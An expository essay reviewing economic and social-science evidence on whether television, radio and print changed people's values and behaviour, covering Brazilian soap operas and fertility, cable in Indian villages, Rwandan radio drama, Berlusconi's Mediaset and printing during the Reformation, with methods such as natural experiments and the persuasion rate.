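# Historical Cases of Technologies Shifting Human Values, Preferences and Behaviour at Scale

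## What a change in values is, and how its cause can be shown

Technologies that reach large populations sometimes change how people behave, and sometimes what they want or consider right. Scholars and campaigners have attributed such changes to broadcast television, the contraceptive pill, cigarettes, gambling machines and social platforms, and many now expect them from conversational AI. Philosophers call it technomoral change when a technology helps change a society's moral norms or values. To show that a technology changed people's values, researchers must establish both that the technology caused the change and that values changed, not only conduct, knowledge or prices. Economists have worked on both problems for decades and still disagree about the second.

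### One change, several explanations

Suppose television reaches a region and women there have fewer children over the next ten years, as happened in Brazil when a network's soap operas spread across the country. The birth records fit several explanations for the decline equally well.

Viewers may have thought contraception was dangerous until a programme corrected them. That is a change in their beliefs about their options, and they may still want exactly what they wanted before. Or costs, which for economists include time as well as money, may have changed. The power line that brought television also brought paid work for women, so each child now costs a mother more in lost wages.

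A social norm is a shared sense of what others do and approve of. A couple who have always wanted two children may plan to have five because the neighbours and a mother-in-law expect it. After several years of seeing small families on television every evening, they conclude that nobody will think ill of them for stopping at two, though the number they want has not changed.

A preference is a person's ranking of options, separate from what the person believes about them or can afford. A woman's preference has changed if she used to rank having five children above having two and now ranks two above five, though her knowledge, costs and neighbours are the same. A value is a general and fairly stable standard by which a person judges conduct or states of the world as good or bad. Wanting a small family for oneself is a preference, while believing that parents in general should have only the children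 they can educate is a value.

But an observer sees only the choice. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (Rosenberg, 2009) points out that preferences determine choice only together with expectations, so a new choice can come from a change in either. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of evidence on advertising, campaigning and fundraising, divides economists' models along the same line. In belief-based models a message works by changing what people think is true, while in preference-based models it works some other way, for instance through emotion or social pressure.

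DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest two signs of the second kind. One is that a message influences people although it carries no information. When a South African lender randomly varied its letters to customers, a photograph of an attractive woman raised borrowing about as much as a cut of two percentage points in the monthly interest rate. The other sign is that people make an effort to avoid the message. In a door-to-door charity drive, a notice left the day before cut the share of households at home by 10 to 25 percent. People would have little reason to avoid a caller who only offered information they were free to ignore. Neither sign is conclusive. A photograph may simply make people more likely to read the letter, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow concede that effects on attention and framing make the two kinds harder to tell apart.

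### The case for fixed tastes

Some economists doubt that changes in preference explain anything. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and that when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for the change in prices or incomes that caused it.

Their argument assumes that people ultimately want things such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music, rather than market goods, and that households produce these things from goods, time and skill. Each has a "shadow price", meaning the value of the goods and time the household needs to produce one more unit. People's ranking of the things they ultimately want stays fixed while the shadow prices change.

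A person who listens to more good music each year may seem to acquire a taste for it. Stigler and Becker argue that the taste stays the same and that listening builds skill, which they call "consumption capital". An hour at a concert then yields more appreciation than it used to, so the person chooses to have more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin, and the user settles for less euphoria. If the user cuts back on euphoria only slightly, heroin use still rises. This looks like a growing craving, but on their account the user's taste for euphoria hasn't changed.

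The same reasoning applies to advertising. Suppose a buyer gets prestige Z from a quantity x of a product such as jewellery. Then Z = g(A) × x, where A is the amount of advertising and g(A) is the prestige that each unit yields, at least in the buyer's mind. The shadow price of prestige is the product's price divided by g(A). An advertisement that doubles g halves this shadow price, and sales rise with no change in what anyone ultimately wants. The reasoning also covers custom. On this view, the young take up new ways faster than the old because they have more years in which to benefit from learning them.

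All the explanations for the fall in births can be restated in these terms, including the last two. Years of watching small households might teach viewers how to enjoy one. People want their neighbours' approval, and it has become easier for small families to get. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) later allowed for such social influences by adding a stock of "social" capital, formed by other people's influence, to the "personal" capital that comes from one's own past.

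The theory's reach also makes it hard to test. Stigler and Becker acknowledged that it cannot be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. An article in Mises Daily, a publication of a free-market institute, objected that they had ruled out changes in taste only by renaming them changes in capital. DellaVigna and Gentzkow list the 1977 paper among the preference-based models, although in that paper advertising works by making the household believe something, correctly or not. Stigler and Becker did name one kind of possible counterevidence, conduct that stays the same while prices and incomes change.

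### The reply, and what would separate the two

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed the evidence that markets, firms and other institutions shape what people want. He uses "preferences" broadly, to cover values, habits, commitments and whatever else accounts for a person's actions, apart from beliefs and capacities.

The most useful test comes from this review. If a new institution has changed only people's incentives, they should return to their earlier conduct when they leave it, but if it has changed their preferences, they will keep the new conduct in settings where the institution's incentives do not apply. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the pattern was significant in eight of the nine groups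 he examined.

An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer comes closer to a controlled test. Groups of five played a game in which each member could pay into a common pot. Everyone gains when all contribute, but each player does best by keeping the money. Some groups first played a modified version in which contributing was also the best choice for each player. Then all groups played the ordinary game, with the same payoffs, for seven rounds. Among the groups that had been allowed to talk, only their earlier games differed, and those that had played the modified version contributed less and showed less concern with fairness in a questionnaire.

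A defender of fixed tastes could still explain this result. Players of the ordinary game had learned what to expect of their partners, which is a belief, and perhaps how to reason about fairness, which is a skill. Consumption capital also persists, so persistence alone does not show that tastes have changed. Stronger evidence would be a change in conduct or judgement where beliefs and prices are the same and the accumulated skill is of no use. In the fertility case, a researcher could compare women who grew up with television and then moved somewhere without it to local women with the same wages, schooling and access to contraception. If the newcomers held the same factual beliefs as the locals but wanted fewer children, and also disapproved more of large families among strangers, price and information would explain little of the difference. A determined theorist could invent another form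 of capital to explain it, but at that point the complaint about definitions seems fair.

Bowles admitted that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. In bargaining experiments, people make less generous offers when the experimenter describes the game as an exchange and lets players earn their roles in a quiz. Bowles took this to mean that markets bring out selfish behaviour already in people's repertoire rather than making people selfish, and he knew of no evidence that the effect outlasts the setting. Later laboratory work suggests real effects on motives. Carpenter (2005) found in *Endogenous Social Preferences* that anonymity and market competition both made participants less concerned with others. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011) surveyed 50 experiments in *Economic incentives and social preferences* and found that payments commonly alter the ethical and public-spirited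 motives they are meant to supplement. These experiments are good evidence that motives can change, but weaker evidence of how long the changes last.

Bowles also notes that people seem to acquire preferences much as they acquire an accent. After long fieldwork in Philadelphia, the linguist William Labov concluded that people pick up their speech from friends and rivals, not from radio announcers. If values spread the same way, a broadcast may influence them mostly through the conversations it starts.

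### Comparing people, and comparing places

Comparing people who use a technology with people who do not often fails to show whether the technology changed their values, because people who already differ tend to choose different media or products (self-selection).

Surveys have long found that people who watch a lot of television are less satisfied with their lives. *Television, health, and happiness* (Chadi and Hoffmann, *Journal of Public Economics*, 2026) found the same pattern in West German data from the 1980s and in a telephone survey from 2015. But this may be because unhappy people watch more television. When Chadi and Hoffmann followed the same individuals from year to year, the negative link with life satisfaction disappeared.

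They then used an accident in how commercial television spread in West Germany. The country had long banned it, and when the ban ended in the 1980s, cable was slow to arrive. Commercial channels could reach most homes only through spare frequencies on public broadcasters' transmitters, and the law did not let them build more transmitters. A few transmitter stations, built decades earlier for other purposes, happened to have a powerful frequency free. From 1988, millions of people in the west of one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, could watch the new channels with an ordinary aerial, while people further east in the same state could not.

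This is a natural experiment, in which chance, terrain or an administrative decision exposes some people to a technology and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. To find out who was exposed, Chadi and Hoffmann calculated signal strength for each square kilometre from the power, height and position of the transmitters and the shape of the land. Then they checked whether exposure was as good as random. For the strongest transmitter it seemed to be, since people inside and outside its range had been alike in age, income and education beforehand. When they added weaker transmitters, the people in range were slightly better educated, so they relied mainly on the strongest.

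People within range of the signal watched about 1.6 hours more a week. Their life satisfaction rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their health did not suffer. The earlier correlation had suggested harm, but this estimate shows a benefit. A second estimate, of 0.18 points for each extra weekly hour, is less reliable because it assumes that the signal affected satisfaction only by adding hours. That assumption would fail if a household simply switched from a public channel to something it liked better. The study measured viewers' satisfaction but not whether their values had changed.

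A second common design uses a staggered rollout, in which a technology arrives in different places at different times. Researchers use the places that do not have it yet to estimate what would have happened without it. Matthew Gentzkow, for example, compared American counties that received television early in the 1950s with similar counties that received it later. Such comparisons are most convincing when the outcome being studied was changing at a similar rate in both groups before the technology arrived.

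Both designs measure differences between places, so they can miss effects that the places share. Suppose women in two regions have 5 children each on average, and ten years later the figure is 4.0 in the region with television and 4.4 in the region without. The estimated effect of television is a fall of 0.4. This leaves out the fall of 0.6 that the regions share, whatever its cause. Television may have caused some of that shared fall too, if viewers talked to cousins in the other region or if national politicians took up the new ideal of the family. Once the second region also has television, the gap may close even though the total effect is at its largest. In Germany, cable and satellite were already bringing commercial channels to the comparison regions by the early 1990s.

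In *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, a survey of research in this field, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015) say they know of no credible estimate of the effect of long-term exposure to violent media on violent crime, because violent content has been everywhere in the United States for so long that no unexposed group remains. Researchers can measure what happens in the days after a violent film opens, but this doesn't show the effect of years of exposure. DellaVigna and La Ferrara would also disregard the correlations that the American Academy of Pediatrics cites instead, since a taste for violence probably drives both the viewing and the violent behaviour. Designs that need an unexposed group are therefore worst at judging the technologies that spread fastest and furthest, which have the best chance of changing a whole society's values.

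### The persuasion rate

A difference between places also depends on how many people the message reached and how many already agreed with it. Economists correct for both with the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message, and not already acting as it urges, who change their action because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = [(yT − yC)/(eT − eC)] × [1/(1 − y0)]

T is the group or place that gets the treatment, such as a new channel, and C is the comparison group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that act as the message urges, and eT and eC are the shares that actually receive it. y0 is the share that would act that way without the message. The formula assumes that the share acting in any group equals y0 plus the share whom the message both reaches and converts, or y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the equation for C from the one for T and solving for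 f gives the formula.

Suppose a party's vote share is 0.5 percentage points higher in towns with a certain channel, the channel's audience is 20 percentage points larger there, and 50 percent of people would have voted for the party anyway. Then f = (0.005/0.20) × (1/0.50) = 0.05, or 5 percent. In a town of 1,000 voters, the channel reaches 200 extra people, of whom 100 already support the party and 5 of the other 100 switch to it.

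Researchers usually don't observe y0, so they use yC instead. This substitution is safe if few people in the comparison group receive the message or if the effect is small. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, raised the deeper objection that people differ in how persuadable they are, so the formula need not describe any actual population. Its result can even exceed 100 percent. Suppose half of a town supports a candidate, and a new channel attracts a tenth of the town, all of them opponents, who all switch. The formula gives (0.10/0.10) × (1/0.50), or 200 percent.

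Jun and Lee showed that data of this kind often support only a range for the persuasion rate in the whole population. If the message never pushes anyone the other way, the lower end of that range is (yT − yC)/(1 − yC), which is about 1 percent in the invented case above. With the data from a well-known study of Fox News, the range ran from 1 to 99 percent. A persuasion rate is therefore best read as a rough figure for the people the new channel drew in. It also counts actions regardless of the reasons for them, so a voter who learned a fact and a voter who acquired a new ideal add equally to f.

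### What the technology displaces

DellaVigna and La Ferrara distinguish the direct effect of a medium, which comes from its content, from the substitution effect, which comes from the activities it displaces. In the German study, time spent on housework fell by about as much as viewing rose. Gentzkow's comparison of counties is a clearer case of substitution. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow report it, television lowered turnout in congressional elections by 2 percentage points per decade, largely because people gave up local newspapers and knew less about local politics. This could happen without any programme persuading people that voting was unimportant. Turnout in presidential elections, which television covered well, fell much less.

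DellaVigna and La Ferrara express this in a small model. Let s be the share of time people spend on an activity, b the activity's effect on some outcome, and b̄ the average effect of everything they do, weighted by time spent. If the activity becomes slightly more attractive, the outcome changes in proportion to s × (b − b̄). The sign of the change depends on how the activity's effect compares with that average, not on whether the activity is harmful in itself.

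As a hypothetical example, suppose that violent films add 2 units of crime, drinking in bars adds 6 and staying at home adds none. One group of young men spends 20 percent of its evenings on films, 30 percent in bars and 50 percent at home, so b̄ is 2.2. A more attractive violent film slightly reduces this group's crime, by 0.04 units, because 0.2 × (2 − 2.2) = −0.04. A second group also spends 20 percent of its evenings on films, but only 10 percent in bars and 70 percent at home, so b̄ is 1 and the same film raises crime by 0.2. The first group's result is consistent with research reviewed by DellaVigna and La Ferrara, which found that violent films reduce violent crime in the short run.

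A researcher can isolate the direct effect when the content changes but the audience stays the same. If one episode of a running soap opera unexpectedly features a gay couple, the usual viewers give up nothing extra to watch it, so any shift in their attitudes that follows comes from what they saw. Such events are brief, however, so researchers can learn little from them about the effects of years of exposure.

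### Five questions for any case

The distinctions above come down to five questions, and the same evidence rarely answers all of them.

1. Did conduct change? Births, votes and purchases leave records, so this is usually the easiest to establish, given a sound comparison.
2. Did stated values change? Someone has to have asked people what they approve of, ideally before and after, and people may answer with what they think is expected of them.
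3. Did the change outlast its cause? If conduct reverts when the price, the signal or the product goes away, a change in incentives explains it well enough. If it persists, a change in preference becomes more likely, though acquired skill or knowledge can persist too.
4. How much of the population did it reach? A high persuasion rate among a small audience may leave a society much as it was, and a low one across a whole country may not.
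5. Did anyone intend its direction? Advertisers and propagandists do. The fall in births in Brazil, by contrast, was a by-product of programmes that people watched for fun.

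## Entertainment television and radio drama

Soap operas and serials can change people's behaviour without presenting an argument. Over months, a viewer may come to care about a character who lives in a way that nobody in the viewer's own town does. If that life works out for the character, the viewer may want it too, or may stop finding it strange. *Mass Media and Social Change* (La Ferrara, 2015), a review of research on developing countries, distinguishes this role-model effect from the effects of the information in programmes and the time people spend on them. For example, a smoker who has known for years that cigarettes are harmful may try to quit only after a favourite character does.

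La Ferrara also offers a reason why light fiction might work better than instruction. Suppose a person has T hours and spends h of them on television, and that some social outcome Y, such as good health choices, depends on both:

Y = m(e) × h + (T − h)

Here e is the amount of educational content, and m(e) is what an hour of viewing contributes compared with an hour of anything else. More educational content raises m but lowers h, because people watch mainly to be entertained. As an invented example, suppose T = 10. A drama with a light message might hold its audience for 4 hours with m = 1.5, giving Y = 12. A preachy one might have m = 2 but hold its audience for only 1 hour, giving Y = 11.

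### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time it treated contraceptive advertising as illegal. Schooling improved slowly, but the share of households with a television rose from 8 percent in 1970 to 81 percent in 1991. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) examined whether televised soap operas had contributed to the fall in fertility.

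Most Brazilians, whatever their class, watched the eight o'clock *novela*, or soap opera, on the network Rede Globo. Globo began broadcasting in 1965. The military government wanted television to unify the country, so it favoured Globo and subsidised credit for buying sets. In 1970 Globo's signal covered 4 of the 3,659 areas into which researchers divided Brazil. It covered about 1,300 by 1980 and 3,147 by 1991.

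For the 2008 draft of the article, La Ferrara and colleagues coded 115 novelas that Globo showed at seven and eight in the evening between 1965 and 1999. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children, 21 percent had one, and none had more than three. This was partly because a typical plot follows four or five families, and large ones would make the cast unmanageable. When a researcher asked middle- and lower-class women to put together pictures of television families and of ordinary ones, they made the television families small, rich and happy, while the ordinary families were poor and unhappy and had more children.

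The main comparison uses the staggered arrival of the signal in 3,475 areas. Across three censuses, women in areas that had gained Globo had fewer children, and the difference was about as large as the one that went with an extra doctor or nurse per 1,000 people. For a finer estimate, La Ferrara and colleagues worked out from the ages of the children in each household when its women had given birth, and then estimated

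B(i, j, t) = β × G(j, t) + controls + a(j) + c(t) + error

B is 1 if woman i in area j gives birth in year t, and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the area had the Globo signal early enough to affect that year's births. a(j) removes permanent differences between areas, and c(t) removes the national trend. The controls include the woman's age, the number of children she already has, and her household's wealth and schooling. β is the change in the yearly chance of a birth associated with the signal.

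The published estimate is that a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 percent of the average. The article, as quoted in Conversable Economist's blog post *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), compares this to the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling for the woman. Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, half a percentage point a year adds up to about 0.18 children per woman. The fertility rate fell by 2.9 between 1970 and 1991, so Globo's arrival would explain roughly 6 percent of the fall (the blog post gives 7 percent). Most of the decline had other causes, or came from television in ways that a comparison between areas cannot detect.

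The effect was larger among poorer and less educated women, and it was concentrated at later ages. In the draft, Globo had no clear effect on births among women under 25 but cut the chance of a birth by 8 percent at ages 25 to 34 and by 11 percent at 35 to 44. This matches what demographers already knew about Brazil, where women still had their first child at about the same age but stopped having children sooner.

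Globo reached the richest regions first, and births there were already lower, so comparing areas with and without Globo could easily mislead. This is less of a concern because politicians handed out broadcasting licences as favours, which had little to do with how many children people in a given area were planning. Before a vote in the late 1980s on extending the government's term, for example, many licences went to companies linked to congressmen who then voted for the extension. La Ferrara and colleagues also followed births in each area from ten years before Globo's arrival to ten years after. They found that births did not decline before the signal came but fell immediately afterwards. A future Globo signal, or a signal in a neighbouring area, did not predict current births.

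These checks link the fall in births to Globo's arrival, but they don't show that its stories were responsible. Couples who spend the evening watching television may simply have less time for each other. To test whether the stories themselves had an influence, La Ferrara and colleagues compared the 20 most popular names for children born around 1994 in a sample of 366 areas with the names of that year's leading characters, which tend to be unusual in Brazil. At least one name matched in 33 percent of the areas with the signal and in 8.5 percent of those without. Parents were clearly paying attention to the stories, though choosing a child's name is a much smaller decision than having a child.

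They also examined SBT, the second most popular network, which relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. SBT's arrival had no significant effect on births, even in areas that Globo had not reached. But SBT had a much smaller audience, so an effect would have been harder to detect.

The characters' ages provide better evidence. Globo's effect in a given year was stronger for women within four years of a leading character's age, and after seasons in which a heroine rose in society. Time spent watching television doesn't explain this pattern well, because all the women in an area had the same channels, and neither does a steady trend towards smaller families, because the heroines' ages went up and down from year to year. La Ferrara and colleagues still call their evidence on content suggestive.

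The census did not record women's attitudes, so even a convincing link to the plots does not show whether their preferences changed or only their beliefs or perception of social norms. La Ferrara concedes in her review that most studies cannot separate the effects of new information from changes in preferences.

### Cable television in Indian villages

In 2001, 2002 and 2003, interviewers in India visited 2,700 households in 180 villages (some of them parts of Delhi) and asked the women about their lives and opinions. During those years 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time, usually because a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged the neighbours for a connection. State television had consisted largely of official news and programmes on economic development. Cable brought game shows and serials about wealthy city families, in which many women worked outside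 the home, ran businesses and had few children.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, compared changes in Indian villages that gained cable with changes in villages that did not. Where cable arrived, women became less accepting of wife-beating and less inclined to prefer sons, reported more say in their own lives, and had fewer pregnancies. In a 2007 draft, Jensen and Oster wrote that cable closed between 45 and 70 percent of the gap between rural and urban attitudes, about the same effect as five years of schooling. Yet the average village had had cable for only six or seven months when the interviewers returned. According to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India*, Jensen and Oster's explanation is that people copy behaviour and attitudes that look desirable, without anyone urging them to.

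Jensen and Oster saw two possible weaknesses in their study. Villages that were already developing might have gained both cable and new attitudes as a result, but changes in attitude between the first two survey rounds did not predict which villages got cable before the third. They also worried that television might only have taught women what an educated interviewer hopes to hear. The results on births and girls' school enrolment reassured them, because these are harder to misreport than attitudes.

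Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed Jensen and Oster's data using the original files and code, and reproduced most of the results. They still found a rise in women's autonomy with several, but not all, of the other ways they tried measuring it. But after correcting what they considered errors and allowing for school quality, they judged the evidence too weak to support the claim about school enrolment.

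The result on violence weakened too. The survey listed six reasons for which a husband might beat his wife, and after cable arrived women accepted 0.16 fewer of them on average. The clearest change was on a question that Jensen and Oster described as asking about a wife whose family fails to provide money or jewellery. About 80 percent of the women surveyed in Tamil Nadu accepted this reason, compared with 3.1 percent in a national survey. The interviewers had actually asked about a wife who takes household money for herself. Excluding this question reduces the fall to 0.11, which is only marginally significant, and the share of women who rejected all six reasons did not change.

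Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, thought an earlier version of this replication was unfair. In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, he accused the replicators of rerunning the analysis until something stopped being significant, and quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that this happened with only 1 of 18 ways of building the index. Özler has a point, since the question the interviewers actually asked was still about wife-beating, and there is a good case for keeping it.

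A more damaging result is that cable had almost no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8 percent of the sample. After cable arrived, educated women accepted 0.32 fewer reasons for a beating, compared with about 0.06 fewer among uneducated women. Özler also criticised the replicators for testing dozens of subgroups, since some will differ by chance, but Jensen and Oster's draft had already reported larger effects among the better educated. Differences in viewing explain only part of this gap, because many uneducated women did see the programmes, apparently to little effect. Among those in homes without a set, 38 percent watched television at least once a week in villages with cable, compared with 7 percent in villages without it.

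Iversen and Palmer-Jones also doubted that the survey was large enough. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. The Indian estimates depended on the 21 villages whose access to cable changed. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones simulated surveys of this design, power was usually very low for effects of the size Jensen and Oster reported.

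Low statistical power also makes positive findings less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive on each of the other 80. With 80 percent power, they will on average find 16 true effects and 4 false ones. With 20 percent power, they will find 4 of each, so half of their findings will be wrong. The Indian study is fair evidence that cable television changed what some educated women told interviewers, but poor evidence of how large the change was.

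### What people believe, and what they think others accept

A woman who tells an interviewer that beating is wrong may be giving her own opinion or the one she thinks respectable people now hold. An experiment in Rwanda measured the two separately. In *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media*, Paluck (2009) assigned Rwandans to listen to one of two radio soap operas for a year. One was set in two fictional communities and carried messages against prejudice and violence, in a country where broadcasts had encouraged genocide in 1994. The other, for the comparison group, was about health. Because both groups followed a radio drama, any difference between them should come from the content.

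The drama about prejudice changed what listeners thought was normal in their society on matters such as marriage between groups, trust and open dissent. It also changed their behaviour, but barely changed their personal beliefs. A father in such an experiment might still think his daughter should marry within the group, yet consent to her marrying an outsider because he believed the neighbours would accept it.

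The Rwandan result makes the Brazilian study weaker evidence of new values, since a change in perceived norms alone could have lowered births. It could also explain why Indian attitudes shifted within months, and why Iversen and Palmer-Jones found some of the same changes among women without a television at home. People can quickly learn what others accept, even if they don't own a television. Iversen and Palmer-Jones, however, suspected that something else had changed in those villages at the same time. Paluck found signs that group discussion played a part, which fits Bowles's comparison with picking up an accent. Still, ethnic prejudice after a genocide may be harder to change than an ideal family size, and one year is a short time in which to change convictions.

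Some surveys do find that television is associated with different preferences. La Ferrara calculated signal strength across Nigeria and found that where it was one standard deviation stronger, women were about 2 percentage points less likely to want another child. They were also less likely to plan to have their daughters circumcised. But there was a much larger difference, 7.6 points, in whether the women had been circumcised themselves. Girls are usually circumcised young, often long before any programme could have influenced their families, so some of these differences between places probably predate their television reception.

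Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026), in *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, gave radios to 1,600 women in Burkina Faso who previously had no access to mass media. Among women who could hear only ordinary programming, contraception use fell by 14 percent and traditional ideas about men and women grew stronger, although theories of modernisation predict that such women will start to want smaller families. In areas where a family planning campaign was broadcast, receiving a radio raised contraception use by 16 percent. The campaign also reduced births by 9 percent. Glennerster and colleagues say the campaign worked because women stopped believing false information, and that attitudes and preferences played little part.

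The Burkina Faso result doesn't refute the Brazilian one, because radio in Burkina Faso differs from a Brazilian novela in more than its content. It does show that mass media don't always push people towards smaller families and more equal marriages. It is also the clearest case here of better information reducing births.

### Teenage mothers on MTV, and votes in Italy

In the United States, the MTV series *16 and Pregnant* showed how pregnancy affects teenagers' sleep, schooling and relationships. It was a documentary rather than a drama, but it too gave viewers people to identify with, in this case as a warning. According to La Ferrara, the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found that it reduced teenage pregnancies in the months after it began. Because viewers chose whether to watch, Kearney and Levine predicted each area's audience from the popularity of other MTV shows there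 in the four months before the series started. They assumed that this earlier popularity had no other connection with changes in teenage births. They also found that Google searches and tweets about birth control rose when the programme was on.

David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner rejected that assumption in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). Areas where MTV was popular also differed from others in ethnic make-up and unemployment, and teenage births were already changing at different rates in different kinds of area. Once they allowed for this, the effect disappeared. They also found an apparent effect of the programme in years before it existed. The searches remain decent evidence that viewers became curious about contraception, but the claim about births is in doubt. The Brazilian study is more believable largely because it passed the same kind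 of test.

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, shows that entertainment can influence how people vote without offering them a role model. The study examined the spread of Mediaset, Silvio Berlusconi's private network, in Italy in the early 1980s. Its channels showed films, cartoons, quizzes and soap operas, with almost no news, and Berlusconi did not enter politics until about ten years later. Some towns received the channels several years before others, partly because of where transmitters and mountains happened to be. When Berlusconi first stood for election in 1994, his party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in the towns with early access.

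The gap came mostly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the old. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei found that people who had grown up with the channels did worse on tests of cognitive skill as adults and were less civic-minded. They think this made Berlusconi's simple, populist language more appealing. They attribute the effect on older people to a habit of watching Mediaset, which later carried news favourable to its owner. The effect on the young could be another case of substitution, if cartoons replaced reading or school work. Neither explanation requires viewers to have learned political values from the entertainment programmes.

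### The five questions

The fall in births in Brazil is well supported, and the experiments in Rwanda and Burkina Faso also found changes in behaviour. Most of these effects were modest.

There is much less evidence that stated values changed. Educated women in India gave different answers after cable arrived, but they may have been reporting a new norm rather than their own beliefs. In Rwanda, Paluck measured norms and personal beliefs separately, and the beliefs hardly changed.

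The Italian case comes closest to showing a change that outlasted its cause. The towns without early access had gained it well before 1994, yet the difference in votes persisted through five elections. In Brazil the birth rate was still lower ten years after Globo arrived, but the novelas never went off the air, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted without them. The Indian survey ended too soon to show whether its effects lasted.

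Globo came to cover about 98 percent of Brazil's municipalities, and a typical novela drew between 60 and 80 million viewers, so a small effect on each woman could change the total number of births substantially. Cable reached Indian villages just as readily, but it seems to have had no effect on more than half of the women surveyed.

Nobody at Globo set out to reduce births, and the novelas did not discuss family planning. But several of the network's writers were in trouble with the military government and used their plots to spread ideas about freedom and the emancipation of women, so the direction of the novelas' influence was not entirely accidental. Deliberate attempts to influence audiences have a mixed record. The Rwandan drama changed norms and behaviour as its makers intended. India's state broadcaster tried something similar in 1984 with *Hum Log*, a serial with discreet messages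 about family planning and equality between the sexes, which reached 90 percent of the audience in the north of the country. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2014), in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, cite a survey of 1,170 people that found no increase in viewers' awareness of women's issues. Research on Indian serials also found that some viewers sided with the traditional characters, even when the writers had given them more independent ones to admire.

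## Print, radio and partisan television news

Unlike most soap opera writers, preachers, propagandists and partisan broadcasters want their audience to do something, such as leave a Church or vote for a party. Their messages can persuade individuals or coordinate people who are each waiting to see what others will do. These two effects are hard to tell apart in practice, but only persuasion requires people to change their minds about the cause itself.

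### Persuasion and coordination

Suppose a man has disliked his government for years but stays away from protests because he expects to find twenty protesters and a hundred police. One evening the radio announces a protest, and he knows the whole town heard it. He now expects a crowd, so he goes, even though his opinion of the government hasn't changed.

A simple rule captures the difference. A person takes part if

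a + b × n ≥ c

where a is how much the person values taking part for its own sake, n is the share of other people the person expects to join, b is how much their company matters, and c is the cost or danger. Say a = 2, b = 10 and c = 6. Someone who expects a fifth of the town to join stays at home, because 2 + 10 × 0.2 is only 4. A persuasive message could bring this person out by raising a to 4. A coordinating message could do it by raising n to 0.4 while a stays at 2. An announcement that the police will stay in their barracks lowers c, which is ordinary information about costs.

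A message can persuade people privately, through a letter or a book, but it can coordinate them only if each person knows that others got it too. Coordination can also affect people who never heard the message, because each person who joins gives friends and neighbours more reason to join. If people stop expecting others to take part, those who joined only because of that expectation should drop out, whereas those who were persuaded may continue alone.

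### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press by 1500. Books became about 85 percent cheaper, partly because of better paper-making and inks. Martin Luther's theses of 1517 attacked the sale of indulgences and other Catholic practices, and printers in several cities soon published them. By 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies.

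Print could persuade people by giving preachers arguments, which they repeated from the pulpit. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages and was cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud to people who could not read. Print could also help people coordinate, as when posters advertised the big events of the Reformation and helped draw crowds. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print let people side silently with causes that had no advocate in their own parish. A sympathiser in a Catholic town could learn from a pamphlet that people elsewhere felt the same.

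*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. In the raw comparison, reported in an earlier version (Rubin 2012), they were slightly less likely to do so. Printers settled in large cities and in cities with a bishop, and the Church was one of their best customers. These cities were slower to leave the Church. After controlling for size, bishops, universities, trade, form of government and location, Rubin found that cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points by 1600. There was no clear difference in 1530, although any effect of print should have been largest at the start of the Reformation.

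Rubin suspected that something unmeasured, such as literacy before printing, was still hiding the effect. He therefore used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning a variable that influences whether the city got a press but has no other connection with its religion. Gutenberg's circle kept the method of casting metal type secret, so presses spread outwards from Mainz as his former assistants and partners moved away.

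In an invented example, 60 percent of cities near Mainz have a press and 40 percent become Protestant. Among similar cities further away, 40 percent have a press and 30 percent become Protestant. The share of cities with a press is therefore 20 percentage points higher near Mainz, and the share that become Protestant is 10 points higher. If presses are the only reason for the religious difference, a press raises a city's chance of becoming Protestant by 10/20, or 50 percentage points.

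Rubin's actual estimates were 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. They depend heavily on the assumption that distance from Mainz mattered only through printing. In the invented example, if 3 of the 10 points came from some other feature of the region, the estimate would fall from 50 to 35. To check for this, Rubin controlled for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli were based. He also found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had a bishop or governed themselves. Still, the estimate for 1560 is more than four times the one he got without the instrument, which is a lot to attribute to unmeasured literacy and Church influence. A different statistical method gave weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was negative, though not statistically significant.

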